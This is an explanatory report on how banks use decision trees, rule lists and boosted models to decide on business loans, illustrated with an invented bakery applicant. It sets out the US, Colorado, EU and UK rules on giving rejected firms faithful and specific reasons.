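# Explaining automated loan decisions to business applicants: legal duties, decision trees and rule lists

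## How a bank decides on a business loan with a classifier

When a business asks a bank for a loan, the bank has to judge how likely the business is to pay it back. Traditionally a loan officer judged this from the firm's accounts and a conversation with its owner, and many banks still work this way. Other banks hand part of the work to a classifier, a program that learns from past loans to sort new applications into classes, such as likely to repay and likely to default. In many places the law lets a rejected firm ask for the reasons. The reasons the bank can truthfully give depend on how it reached the decision and on what kind of model it used.

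Take an invented case. A bakery company applies for a loan. It has traded for 3 years, and its account was overdrawn on 14 days in the past year. Its coverage ratio, which is the cash it has available divided by the loan payments due, is 1.10: for every 100 it must pay, it has 110. The bank runs the application through a classifier and declines. (The applicant is a company. For a sole trader, a person who runs a business in their own name, the law is partly different.)

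### From the form to the decision

The bank first checks the application against its policy rules, which are fixed conditions that apply regardless of the classifier's output. For example, a bank might refuse all firms outside its region or all firms with unpaid tax. An application that fails this check may never reach the classifier, and then the explanation for the refusal is the rule itself. Banks evidently do consider exceptions to these rules. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, reports that 70% of banks surveyed in 2022 said an exception to credit policy makes a review take longer.

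Next the bank gets data from credit bureaus, companies that collect repayment records and sell reports and scores on firms and people. For a small firm, the owner's credit record often matters more than the firm's. The FDIC found that 87% of banks look at a personal credit score for most or all loans of $25,000, while only 19% look at a credit score for the business. A bakery can therefore be refused a loan because its owner made late credit card payments.

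The classifier combines the application form, the bureau data and the bank's own records into a score, here the model's estimate of the applicant's default risk. A higher score therefore means a riskier applicant, although many commercial scores give safer borrowers higher numbers. Among US banks with automated underwriting, 94% at least sometimes use personal credit scores in their models, 75% the coverage ratio and 62% the overdraft history, so the bakery's two weak figures are common inputs.

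The bank then compares the score with its cut-off, the level beyond which it declines. The bakery's bank declines above 8%, so it would turn down a firm with a 9% risk, even though such a firm would repay more than nine times in ten. The cut-off is this low because a lender gains little from a loan that goes well and loses a lot on one that fails. Suppose the bank earns 4 on every 100 it lends if the firm repays, and loses 46 if the firm defaults. At a default risk of *p* its expected gain is 4(1 − *p*) − 46*p*, which falls to zero at *p* = 4/50, or 8%. When this bank declines a firm, it has judged the risk too high for what it would earn on the loan, which is different from predicting that the firm will fail.

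Finally, a loan officer may overrule the model in either direction, though banks differ a lot in how much they allow this. The officer's advantage is what bankers call soft information, which loses its meaning outside its context, such as a business plan that the owner talks through in person. Hard information, such as a credit score or a balance sheet figure, is easy to pass on and suits a model. An officer might know that the bakery's 14 overdrawn days all fell in the month when its oven broke down. According to an FDIC survey, decision-makers meet the applicant at 89% of small banks and 39% of large ones. In the same survey, 67% of banks said that an insufficient coverage ratio increases the number of people who must approve a loan, which suggests that many banks would give the bakery's file a second look.

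Thirteen banks in Europe described their use of AI to the European Central Bank in meetings between May and August 2025. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that AI models support human decisions in credit scoring, except on small retail loans, which banks sometimes automate. The banks did not agree on what a "human in the loop" meant, and in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

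Reasons drawn from the model don't explain a refusal if the firm failed a policy rule, or if an officer turned it down even though its score was good enough. We assume that the bakery passed the policy rules and was refused because of its score alone, with no officer stepping in.

### How widely banks use such models for business loans

Headline figures for AI use in banking are high, but they count any use of AI, even a chatbot that summarises meeting notes, so they are weak evidence of its use in business credit. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a factsheet from the European Banking Authority, reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. It lists credit scoring among the uses, but describes it only for individuals. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gives a figure of more than 85% for large banks under European supervision in the speech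 *Technology is neutral, governance is not*. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of UK financial firms use AI.

The number is much smaller for credit scoring. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI for this purpose, and the ECB put those ten at about 67% of the large banks that report having such systems in production, which implies a total of roughly 15. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, the newsletter article that accompanied the workshop results, write that 110 large banks reported in 2024, so the share would be about one in seven. Even this figure includes both consumer and business loans. Singh and colleagues also warn against generalising from the 13 banks to the whole sector. The banks were describing themselves to their own supervisor, which gave them a reason to appear in control.

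The most direct evidence on business loans comes from an FDIC survey with a sample designed to represent the whole US. Over a quarter of the country's banks responded. Leaving credit cards aside, 46% of large banks, which the FDIC defines as those with at least $10 billion in assets, used a credit-scoring model to automate small business lending, compared with 9% of small banks. Automation was mostly limited to small loans. Among large banks, 28% could automatically approve a loan of $25,000, 11% a loan of $250,000 and 1% a loan of $1 million. Across banks of all sizes, fewer than one in thirty approved any such loans automatically.

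The FDIC has no product to sell, and its survey covers the right kind of loan, but the answers date from 2022, which is old for data on AI. The breakdown by loan size counts automatic approvals, so it doesn't show how many firms are refused automatically, which is the case that matters for explanations. Theifdef term "credit-scoring model" is also broad and could mean an old-fashioned points table. The European workshops give a partial answer about the type of model. Singh and colleagues report that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, and the ECB adds that none used generative AI for it. Most ran the new models alongside older ones or replaced the older ones gradually.

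Spiegel (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, a letter by four economists for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that heavier use of AI by banks is associated with a declining share of small business lending, higher returns on assets and more problem loans. The letter suggests that AI helps banks process hard data, and that they then make fewer of the small business loans that rest on personal relationships. *Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the letter measures a bank's use of AI by the skills requested in its job advertisements. This is a rough measure, and the association does not show that AI caused any bank to refuse any firm a loan.

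An earlier study, *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, seems to point the other way. It uses a Census Bureau survey in which the share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks with more AI lent more to distant small firms, about which they had little soft information, and had fewer defaults among them. The case that this effect is causal relies on each bank's closeness to AI vendors and assumes that this closeness affects distant lending only through AI. Both findings can be true, because a bank may lend to more distant bakeries while small business loans shrink as a share of its total lending. In both cases hard data replace personal acquaintance, which can hurt a firm that looks worse on paper than in person.

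The trade article *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes more advanced use. It reports that AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. PYMNTS is a commercial publisher with industry sponsors, so its account is weaker evidence than a survey. Still, banks' use of AI has plausibly grown, and the 2022 figures are probably too low by now. A classifier is still most likely to assess a business applicant who asks a large bank for a small loan.

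### The bakery's tree

A decision tree is a model made of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which is the end of a branch, and all applicants who reach the same leaf get the same result. The bakery's bank built its tree from 4,000 past loans. The first question is whether the coverage ratio is below 1.25. The next question is about overdrawn days in the past year for firms below that level, and about years of trading for the rest. The score in each leaf is the share of past loans there that defaulted.

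| Coverage ratio | Second question | Past loans | Defaults | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | More than 10 overdrawn days | 500 | 60 | 12% | Decline |
| Below 1.25 | 10 overdrawn days or fewer | 800 | 40 | 5% | Approve |
| 1.25 or more | Under 2 years of trading | 300 | 30 | 10% | Decline |
| 1.25 or more | 2 years of trading or more | 2,400 | 48 | 2% | Approve |

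The bakery, with a ratio of 1.10 and 14 overdrawn days, falls in the leaf with a 12% default risk. That is above 8%, so the bank declines the loan.

Neither figure alone would have led to a refusal. Of the 1,300 past borrowers with a ratio below 1.25, 100 defaulted, or 7.7%, which is just under the cut-off. For firms with a ratio of 1.25 or more, the tree does not use overdrawn days. A letter that gave "insufficient coverage ratio" as the only reason would therefore leave out the overdrawn days, which made the difference between approval and refusal.

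The same model fits into a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the applicant gives the answer:

1. If the coverage ratio is below 1.25 and the firm had more than 10 overdrawn days, decline (12%).
2. Otherwise, if the coverage ratio is below 1.25, approve (5%).
3. Otherwise, if the firm has traded for under 2 years, decline (10%).
4. Otherwise, approve (2%).

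The bakery fits the first rule, so the bank doesn't check the others. The order of the rules matters because each "otherwise" means that no earlier rule applied. Rule 3 therefore declines a young firm only if rules 1 and 2 don't apply to it. For example, the bank approves a one-year-old firm with a ratio of 1.20 and 3 overdrawn days under rule 2.

Two single changes would each have won the bakery its loan:

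- **10 overdrawn days or fewer, instead of 14.** The bakery would move to the leaf with a 5% risk.
- **A coverage ratio of at least 1.25, instead of 1.10.** With its 3 years of trading, the bakery would move to the leaf with a 2% risk.

Each of these is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ for the bank to decide differently. The bakery can reduce its count of overdrawn days only by avoiding new ones and waiting for the old ones to drop out of the twelve-month count. To reach a ratio of 1.25, it needs 125 in cash for every 100 of payments, or lower payments. With cash of 110, payments would have to fall from 100 to 88. If payments on the new loan count in the ratio, the bakery might reach 1.25 by asking for a smaller loan or a longer term.

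A longer trading record would not help the bakery as things stand, but its 3 years matter to the second counterfactual. A one-year-old bakery that raised its ratio from 1.10 to 1.25 would move from the 12% leaf to the 10% leaf for young firms, and the bank would decline it again. The bank would also approve a one-year-old firm with few overdrawn days at a ratio of 1.20 but decline it at 1.30. This can happen in any tree whose branches contain different questions, and applicants can easily miss it when they see only their own refusal.

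Anyone can find such oddities by hand in a tree of this size, but not in a gradient-boosted model. That kind of model adds up hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. One tree might raise the bakery's score a little for its low ratio, another might lower it for its 3 years of trading, and a third might raise it for a combination of overdrawn days and the owner's credit record. The score is the sum of all the trees, so no single branch contains the reason for the refusal. Banks accept this because the sum is often more accurate. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) describes such combinations as performing substantially better than single trees but being harder to interpret. When European banks report "tree-based" models, the term covers both small single trees and these combinations.

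### Faithful explanations and valid ones

Suppose the bank writes to the bakery: "We declined your application because your coverage ratio is below 1.25 and your account was overdrawn on more than 10 days." Such a sentence can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with this application. The bank's sentence is perfectly faithful because it repeats the two answers that led to the leaf. If the bank had blamed a short trading history, the sentence would have been unfaithful, because the bakery's path through the tree contains no question about trading history.

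Validity is how often the rule given as an explanation is true of the firms it covers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that members of the public may read each leaf of a decision tree as a logical rule. Even a faithful letter could easily lead the bakery's owner to believe that firms with these two features default. That rule is true of only 60 of the 500 past borrowers in the leaf. The weaker claim that such firms default more than 8% of the time is true of these past loans.

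A rule can also describe past borrowers accurately without being the reason for the bank's decision. Suppose the bank decides with gradient-boosted trees and uses the small tree only to write letters. The small tree's rules are still as true of past borrowers as before, but the boosted model may have rejected the bakery mainly because of its owner's credit record. In that case, the letter is unfaithful to the decision even though everything it says about the bakery's accounts is correct.

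### What an applicant can use an explanation for

When bank supervisors talk about explainability, they mostly have the bank's needs in mind. Machado wants decision-makers to understand what drives a model's output, risk managers to be able to challenge it, and auditors to be able to review it. Applicants use explanations for other purposes, so the explanations they get must meet different requirements.

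The simplest use of an explanation is to correct an error. Suppose that 4 of the bakery's 14 overdrawn days belong to another company with a similar name. The correct count is 10, which does not exceed the rule's limit of 10, so the bank should have approved the loan at a 5% risk. The owner can discover this only if the letter mentions overdrawn days, and preferably how many. For this purpose, almost all that matters is faithfulness, meaning that the letter names the data the model actually used. The owner does not need the rule to be a good guide to other firms.

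An owner whose data are correct will want to know how to do better next time. A counterfactual with numbers is more useful for this than a list of reasons, because the bakery cannot tell from "too many overdrawn days" whether to aim for 12 or 2. The advice must also still hold at the next application. If the bank lowers its cut-off from 8% to 4% in the meantime, a bakery that has cut its overdrawn days to 9 will have a 5% risk, and the bank will decline it again. Validity matters too, because an owner who reorganises the firm's finances around a rule would like it to describe accurately which firms get into trouble.

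Explanations can also help expose discrimination, though a single letter seldom will. The bakery's tree contains no question about the owner's sex or ethnic origin, but its two-year rule would disadvantage any group whose firms tend to be newer. The bakery's refusal would not reveal this, because the rule played no part in it. Finding it requires seeing the whole tree or comparing the outcomes of many applicants. A single letter does, however, give others a claim to check. If the bank says it declined the bakery for a ratio of 1.10 and 14 overdrawn days, but a loan officer overruled the model to approve another firm with the same figures and an owner of a different sex or ethnic origin, the bank has a difference in treatment to explain.

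## The US duty to give reasons to business applicants

In the US, a business that is refused a bank loan can usually find out why, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives refused applicants a right to a written statement of reasons. The Act also forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race, religion or marital status. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains, together with an official commentary. Lawyers call a refusal an adverse action and the message reporting it an adverse action notice.

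### How businesses got the same rights as consumers

Business applicants used to have weaker rights than consumers. A refused firm could get written reasons only by asking in writing within 30 days, and the lender did not have to tell the firm it could ask. Congress changed this in October 1988 with the Women's Business Ownership Act, which was meant to give small-business owners the same procedural rights as consumers.

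The Board then had to define a small business. Its final rule appears in *Federal Reserve Board Amends Regulation B* (1989), a bulletin from the Office of Thrift Supervision, a now-defunct bank supervisor. The Board first proposed a limit of $500,000 in yearly revenue, then doubled it to $1 million, which covered about 86% of for-profit businesses. Small lenders had complained that even the lower limit would cover virtually all their loans. The limit is still $1 million, but prices have more than doubled since 1989, so a firm at the limit today has less than half the real revenue of one at the limit then.

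### The two revenue tiers

The current rules are in paragraph (a)(3) of the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The period for keeping records comes from the Board's 1989 rule.

| | Revenue of $1 million or less | Revenue above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| When the lender must report its decision | Within 30 days of a completed application | Within a reasonable time (30 days always qualifies) |
| How it may report the decision | Orally or in writing | Orally or in writing |
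| Whether it must mention the right to reasons | Yes, unless it sends the reasons anyway | No |
| What the firm must do to get reasons | Ask within 60 days of hearing the decision | Ask in writing within 60 days of hearing the decision |
| When the lender must supply them | Within 30 days of the request | No deadline stated |
| How long it must keep the file | 12 months | 60 days, or 12 months if the firm asks for reasons |

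Suppose the bakery is in the US and had revenue of $600,000 last year. The bank receives the last document it needs on March 1, which completes the application, so it must report its decision by March 31. It may do that by phone, but it must also either send its reasons or tell the bakery in writing that it can ask for them, and whom to ask. If the bakery waits the full 60 days to ask and the bank then takes its full 30 days to respond, the reasons arrive on June 29, almost four months after the application was completed.

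The bank may give the written notice of this right with the application papers. An owner filling in a loan application has little reason to study what happens after a refusal, and may not remember the notice when the bank phones with a refusal a month later.

A lender must tell a larger firm that its loan application was denied, but does not have to say that the firm can ask why. If the firm doesn't ask in writing within 60 days, it loses its right to the reasons, and the lender may discard the file.

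The lender may rely on what the applicant says about its revenue. New businesses and individuals who borrow for business purposes fall in the lower tier. If a sole trader applies as such, the tier depends on the revenue of the business. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants*, a trade association guide, notes that a lender may instead treat all business applicants as if they were in the lower tier.

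Several kinds of credit and application follow different rules:

- **Trade credit.** If a supplier sells the bakery an oven and lets it pay later, the rules for larger firms apply, whatever the bakery's revenue. If a bank finances the same oven, the ordinary tiers apply.
- **Factoring.** A firm that sells its unpaid invoices is not borrowing, so the Act doesn't apply. If the deal includes some credit, the lender follows the rules for larger firms.
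- **Very small lenders.** A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may do everything orally, including giving the reasons.
- **Telephone applications.** If a firm in the lower tier applies entirely by phone, the lender may also tell it about the right to reasons by phone.
- **Existing credit lines.** A request to draw money under an existing line is not an application, so a refusal does not trigger the duty.
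- **Several lenders at once.** If a broker sends the bakery's application to five lenders and the bakery accepts one offer, the other four owe it nothing. If it accepts none, each lender that refused must give notice, directly or through the broker.

A lender may refuse an incomplete application for that reason, or write to the firm and set a deadline for the missing items. But if the lender already has enough data to decide and makes a decision, it may not give "incomplete application" as its reason.

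### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach the required score. Both statements are true of nearly every refusal, so they do not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives more detail. Its examples come from consumer lending, such as the age of an applicant's car, but the consumer paragraph also covers firms in the lower revenue tier. The text is less clear about larger firms, because the specificity rule refers only to statements under that paragraph, and larger firms are entitled simply to "the reasons". However, the Act itself requires specific reasons, so a lender would probably be unwise to send a larger firm a vague answer.

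The stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If a model produced the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors in that model, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. A letter to the bakery that mentioned its coverage ratio but not its overdrawn days would break this last rule. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

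A lender must also name a principal factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment. For example, if the age of the applicant's car counted against the application, the lender must say so. The bank must report truthfully what its model used, but it does not have to prove that the model is valid, for example by showing the bakery that firms with many overdrawn days default more often.

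Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the law the same way for consumer credit in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that both the regulation's text and the law's purposes require faithful explanations. They also show that researchers measure faithfulness in conflicting ways. One test keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the model gives about the same answer. Another removes those factors and checks whether the answer changes a lot. The two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Regulation B contains no such test, so a lender and its critic could agree that reasons must be faithful but disagree about whether the reasons in a particular letter are.

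Under the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. In the CFPB's example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". Most people will guess correctly whether an ordinary factor was too high or too low, but with a decision tree the obvious guess can be wrong. The bakery's bank approves a one-year-old firm with 3 overdrawn days at a coverage ratio of 1.20 but declines it at 1.30. If the bank lists "coverage ratio" and "time in business" as its reasons for declining such a firm, the letter is arguably accurate, because both factors mattered. But the owner will almost certainly conclude that the ratio was too low, work hard to raise it to 1.50, and be declined again.

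### How a lender may choose the principal reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both descriptions were clearly written with a points table in mind, in which each factor earns the applicant some points and the lender adds them up.

Suppose another bank assesses the bakery with such a table, in which more points mean a safer applicant. The pass mark is 60, and the bakery gets 53.

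| Factor | Bakery | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Overdrawn days | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Years of trading | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| Owner's credit record | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 53 | 61 | 84 |

Under the first method, the bank compares the bakery with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and picks the factors on which the bakery fell furthest behind them. The bakery is 7 points behind on overdrawn days and 4 behind on coverage ratio, level on the owner's credit record, and 3 ahead on years of trading. The bank therefore gives overdrawn days and coverage ratio as its reasons.

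Under the second method, the bank compares the bakery with the average of all applicants. The bakery is 12 points behind on coverage ratio, 10 on the owner's credit record, 8 on overdrawn days and 1 on years of trading. If the bank lists two reasons, the owner's credit record now replaces overdrawn days.

The reasons therefore depend on the reference profile, which is the applicant or group with which the lender compares the refused firm. Both answers are true, but the first is more useful to an owner who wants to be approved next time, because it identifies what separated the bakery from firms that were only just approved. The second also includes differences from very strong applicants, whom the bakery doesn't need to match. A bank that used the second method would be safer listing three reasons, because the list would then include the overdrawn days, and lenders are banned from leaving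 out a principal reason.

A decision tree doesn't assign points to each factor, so neither method fits it directly. With the bakery's small tree, the bank can read the reasons from the branch the application followed. A bank that uses gradient-boosted trees must first calculate how much each factor contributed, which is harder and more disputed.

### When both a model and an officer decide

Many business loan applications go through a model and then a loan officer. Under the commentary, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the model's score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the model. If the application passed the model but an officer then refused it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model used some of the same factors.

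Suppose a bank uses the bakery's tree but sends any firm with a risk between 8% and 11% to an officer instead of declining it. A one-year-old café with a ratio of 1.30 has a risk of 10%, so an officer reads its business plan, finds the sales forecast unrealistic and declines the loan. The bank must then give reasons from both stages, which here are the café's short trading record and its unrealistic forecast.

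The duty to give reasons also applies to rejections under a policy rule. If a bank automatically turns away firms with unpaid tax, it must give the unpaid tax as the reason and can't just cite "our lending policy".

In practice, these rules depend on the bank recording who made each decision and why. An officer who reviews a file after the model has flagged it may not know whether the decision came from the model's flag or their own review. This is a greater problem for business loans than for credit cards because officers are more often involved.

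### The bakery's notice, drafted well and badly

An adequate notice to the bakery could be very short:

> Example Bank, 10 Main Street, Springfield
>
> We have declined your company's application for a business loan. Our principal reasons were:
>
> - Coverage ratio too low (cash available compared with loan payments due)
> - Too many overdrawn days on the company's account in the past twelve months
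>
> [Statement that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending, with the name and address of the agency that supervises the bank]

This names both factors that led to the refusal and nothing else. It even exceeds the minimum slightly, because the bank could have left out "too low" and "too many". Compare a second version:

> We have declined your company's application for a business loan. The application did not meet our lending standards, and your company did not achieve a qualifying score.

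This is an inadequate statement of reasons because it combines the two stock answers that Regulation B rules out. The bank could lawfully leave the reasons out of its first letter and tell the bakery of its right to request them, but it can't answer that request with this statement.

A bank is more likely to give a reason that is specific but wrong. In 1989 the Board published a sample notice for business credit, with illustrative reasons that include "Lack of established earnings record" and "Slow or past due in trade or loan payments". A busy bank might pick whichever seems closest. Neither applies to the bakery, because the tree did not use its earnings record and an overdrawn account is not a late loan payment.

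Even the good version omits the bakery's own figures, which would help the owner spot an error, and the limits of 1.25 and 10, which would give the owner targets. A bank with a small decision tree could add all four numbers in one line, and the notice rules don't forbid it.

### When the bank has used the owner's credit report

The bakery's tree uses only data about the company, but most US banks also check the owner's personal credit score for small business loans. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit reports on individuals, may then also apply. It requires a lender to give notice when it takes adverse action against an individual based wholly or partly on that person's credit report.

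America's Credit Unions notes that the duty can apply when a bank refuses a sole trader a business loan because of something in their personal credit report. The bank must then disclose that it used outside information. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks.

These factors explain why a bureau gave the owner a low score, but the bank must still explain its own decision under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If it refused the loan because of the owner's unpaid debts, the CFPB requires it to say so, and saying only that it consulted a credit report isn't enough.

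The credit reporting law protects individuals, so the bakery, as a company, has no rights under it. The owner may well have guaranteed the loan, promising to repay it if the company can't. A guarantor's position is less clear. The law takes its meaning of "adverse action" in credit decisions from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that act's Regulation B treats guarantors as applicants only for its rules on signatures. On that reading, a bank that refuses the company has not taken adverse action against the guarantor and owes the guarantor no separate notice.

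If the owner's credit record was a principal reason for the bank's decision, the bank must say so in its statement to the company. But the owner, whose credit report may contain an error, would not necessarily receive the score or the name of the credit bureau. Some banks may send the owner a notice anyway to be safe.

### Does the law require decision trees?

The US notice rules govern the statement that the applicant receives, and they name no type of model that a lender must or must not use. The commentary expressly allows various methods of selecting reasons from a scoring system. Some technical papers on credit scoring therefore overstate the law when they claim that it requires lenders to use decision trees, or at least models that people can read.

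The regulation's treatment of loan officers supports the same conclusion. A lender may refuse a firm entirely on an officer's judgment, as long as it reports the factors the officer actually reviewed. Nobody can read an officer's reasoning as a sequence of yes-or-no questions, so it would be strange for the same regulation to require such a sequence from a computer without saying so.

The duty to give reasons has no exception for complicated models. A bank that can't work out why its model refused an applicant can't give accurate reasons, so it can't lawfully use that model to refuse firms that are entitled to them. A small decision tree avoids this problem because the branch that an application follows contains the reasons. Other banks calculate reasons from a complex model, and Shanklin and colleagues examine one US bank's proposed procedure for doing this. Whether such a procedure complies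 depends on whether its reasons are accurate, and judging that requires examining the method, not just the type of model.

Using a decision tree does not guarantee a lawful notice. A tree might apply twelve tests before it reaches a refusal, and the bank must still decide which of them were principal reasons. The bank could also send the wrong letter, or list only the first test. The law gives a cautious lender a reason to prefer small trees and rule lists, but it does not require them.

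### What has changed since 2022

The CFPB used to state explicitly that lenders may not use complex algorithms for credit decisions if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It said this in a May 2022 circular, a public statement of how it reads the law. In a second circular, in September 2023, it added that a lender may not just tick the nearest reason on a sample form's standard list if that reason doesn't reflect the real one. That would apply to a bank that blamed the bakery's refusal on late loan payments.

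The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed a clear warning, but the rules that the circulars interpreted are still in place. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Under the text of these rules, a bank that told the bakery "the algorithm is too complex to explain" would be no safer now than in 2024, though how likely anyone is to check is a separate question.

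A bigger change in 2026 concerned discrimination. Under the "effects test", an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking lending policy that harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend this. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that a rule published in April removed this test from July 21, 2026. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons.

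The change does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons. If the two-year limit in the bakery's tree hurts a group whose firms tend to be newer, that effect alone no longer counts as discrimination under the Act. The bank would still break the law if it had deliberately chosen the limit as a stand-in for ethnic origin, but a notice that lists "time in business" is weak evidence of intent. Cooley adds that some state laws may still allow claims based on effects.

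A third change reduces the data the government will collect on refusals. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010, requires lenders to report data on small business applications. The CFPB's 2023 version of the rule included the reasons for each denial. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), a consultancy's summary, the 2026 version drops them, along with pricing and several other items. It also covers only applicants with revenue of $1 million or less, down from $5 million, and only lenders that make at least 1,000 covered loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100. Compliance starts on January 1, 2028.

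The reporting rule does not affect the bakery's right to its own reasons, because it only governs what lenders send to the CFPB. But the data will show that a firm was refused, but not why. Researchers will not be able to check from them, for instance, whether one bank gives "coverage ratio" as its reason for nine refusals out of ten, or whether firms with similar owners receive different explanations. They will still need individual banks' files to study the reasons given in business lending.

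### Whether Colorado's AI law covers business loans

Colorado will add a state duty on January 1, 2027, when *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, takes effect. The act applies when a system that processes personal data materially influences a decision about a consumer's access to certain services, including "a financial or lending service". It doesn't limit this to personal loans, whereas *SB25-318*, a 2025 bill, would have covered only credit to an individual for personal, family or household purposes.

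The Colorado act's definition of "consumer" limits who has rights under it. The act takes its basic definition from the state's privacy law, where a consumer is a resident acting only in an individual or household context. It adds any individual whose access or eligibility a business evaluates in one of the decisions it covers. A company is not an individual under either part. The bakery therefore has no rights under the act, even if the bank's model used its owner's personal data, because the decision is about the company's access to credit.

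It is unclear whether a sole trader counts as a consumer. The borrowed definition suggests that someone who seeks money for a business does not, while the added words "any individual" suggest the opposite. Lawmakers also lifted the privacy law's exclusion of people acting commercially, but only for the right to have incorrect data corrected. That helps a sole trader who wants to correct an error, but it could also mean that the exclusion still applies to the rest of the act.

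The reported wording of Colorado's final rules does not settle whether a sole trader's business loan counts as a lending service. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), then a draft, defined a lending service as extending credit or a loan. The state has since adopted final rules, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes their definition as one of "consumer financial or lending services". The addition of "consumer" may exclude business loans, or it may only repeat the act's own limit to consumers.

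A covered sole trader would get somewhat more than federal law provides. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe in plain language what part the system played and how to ask about the data it used. The applicant can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a review by a trained person with power to change the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The August draft would also have required the lender to state the principal reasons and disclose any risk score behind them. Regulation B doesn't require a bank to reveal its own score.

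Lenders may combine the two notices, but an ordinary federal notice is enough only if it also contains what Colorado requires. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a sole trader who receives a poor explanation in early 2027 can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) reported in May that the attorney general had agreed, in a lawsuit over the 2024 law, to hold off enforcement until the rules were final and the court had ruled on a request to block the law. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticises that phrase as undefined and not binding.

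## European and UK rules on explaining a company's rating

A company that is turned down for a loan in the EU also has a right to an explanation, but only of its rating. Article 431 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, officially *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), requires banks to explain their "rating decisions" to small and medium-sized firms (SMEs) and other corporate loan applicants who ask, in writing if requested. The administrative costs must be proportionate to the size of the loan.

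A rating is the risk grade that a bank assigns to a borrower under banking rules. Those rules make a bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money, so that the owners bear losses before the depositors do. With its supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own ratings to calculate how much of this money each loan requires. Suppose the bakery's bank is in the EU and has ten grades, from 1 for the safest firms to 10 for the riskiest. Grade 8 covers default risks from 10% to 15%, so it includes the bakery, whose risk is 12%.

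### How the duty became binding

Under Article 145(4) of a 2006 directive, banks "should" explain their rating decisions on request. Countries had to adopt their own measures if the industry's voluntary practice proved inadequate.

A directive leaves each country to write the rule into national law. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Market Practices and Policies on SME Rating*, a study by outside researchers from about the time the regulation took effect, describes several approaches. Hungary made the duty compulsory for banks, and the UK regulator changed "should" to "must". German banks publicly promised that any corporate client seeking credit above a certain amount could get information about its rating. The amount was apparently €750,000, far more than most bakeries would ask for. A German parliamentary paper nevertheless concluded that the banks had largely kept this promise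 and that no law was needed.

The regulation changed "should" to "shall" from January 2014, which gave banks throughout the EU a binding duty to explain, without the need for national laws. It also dropped the threat of national measures, which had been the only text giving governments a reason to check whether banks were explaining anything.

### What a bank has to explain

The regulation doesn't specify what an explanation must contain. In 2013 someone asked the European Banking Authority whether a bank had to reveal an applicant's exact probability of default, its grade on the bank's internal scale, or something else. The reply, number 2013_240 in the authority's *Single Rulebook Q&A* (2014), recommends a "pragmatic, proportional and common sense approach" and suggests that a bank might provide the rating, the methodology and, where relevant, the probability of default or the band it falls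 in. Ireland's central bank had given its banks nearly the same advice under the directive, adding that it did not seek to be prescriptive.

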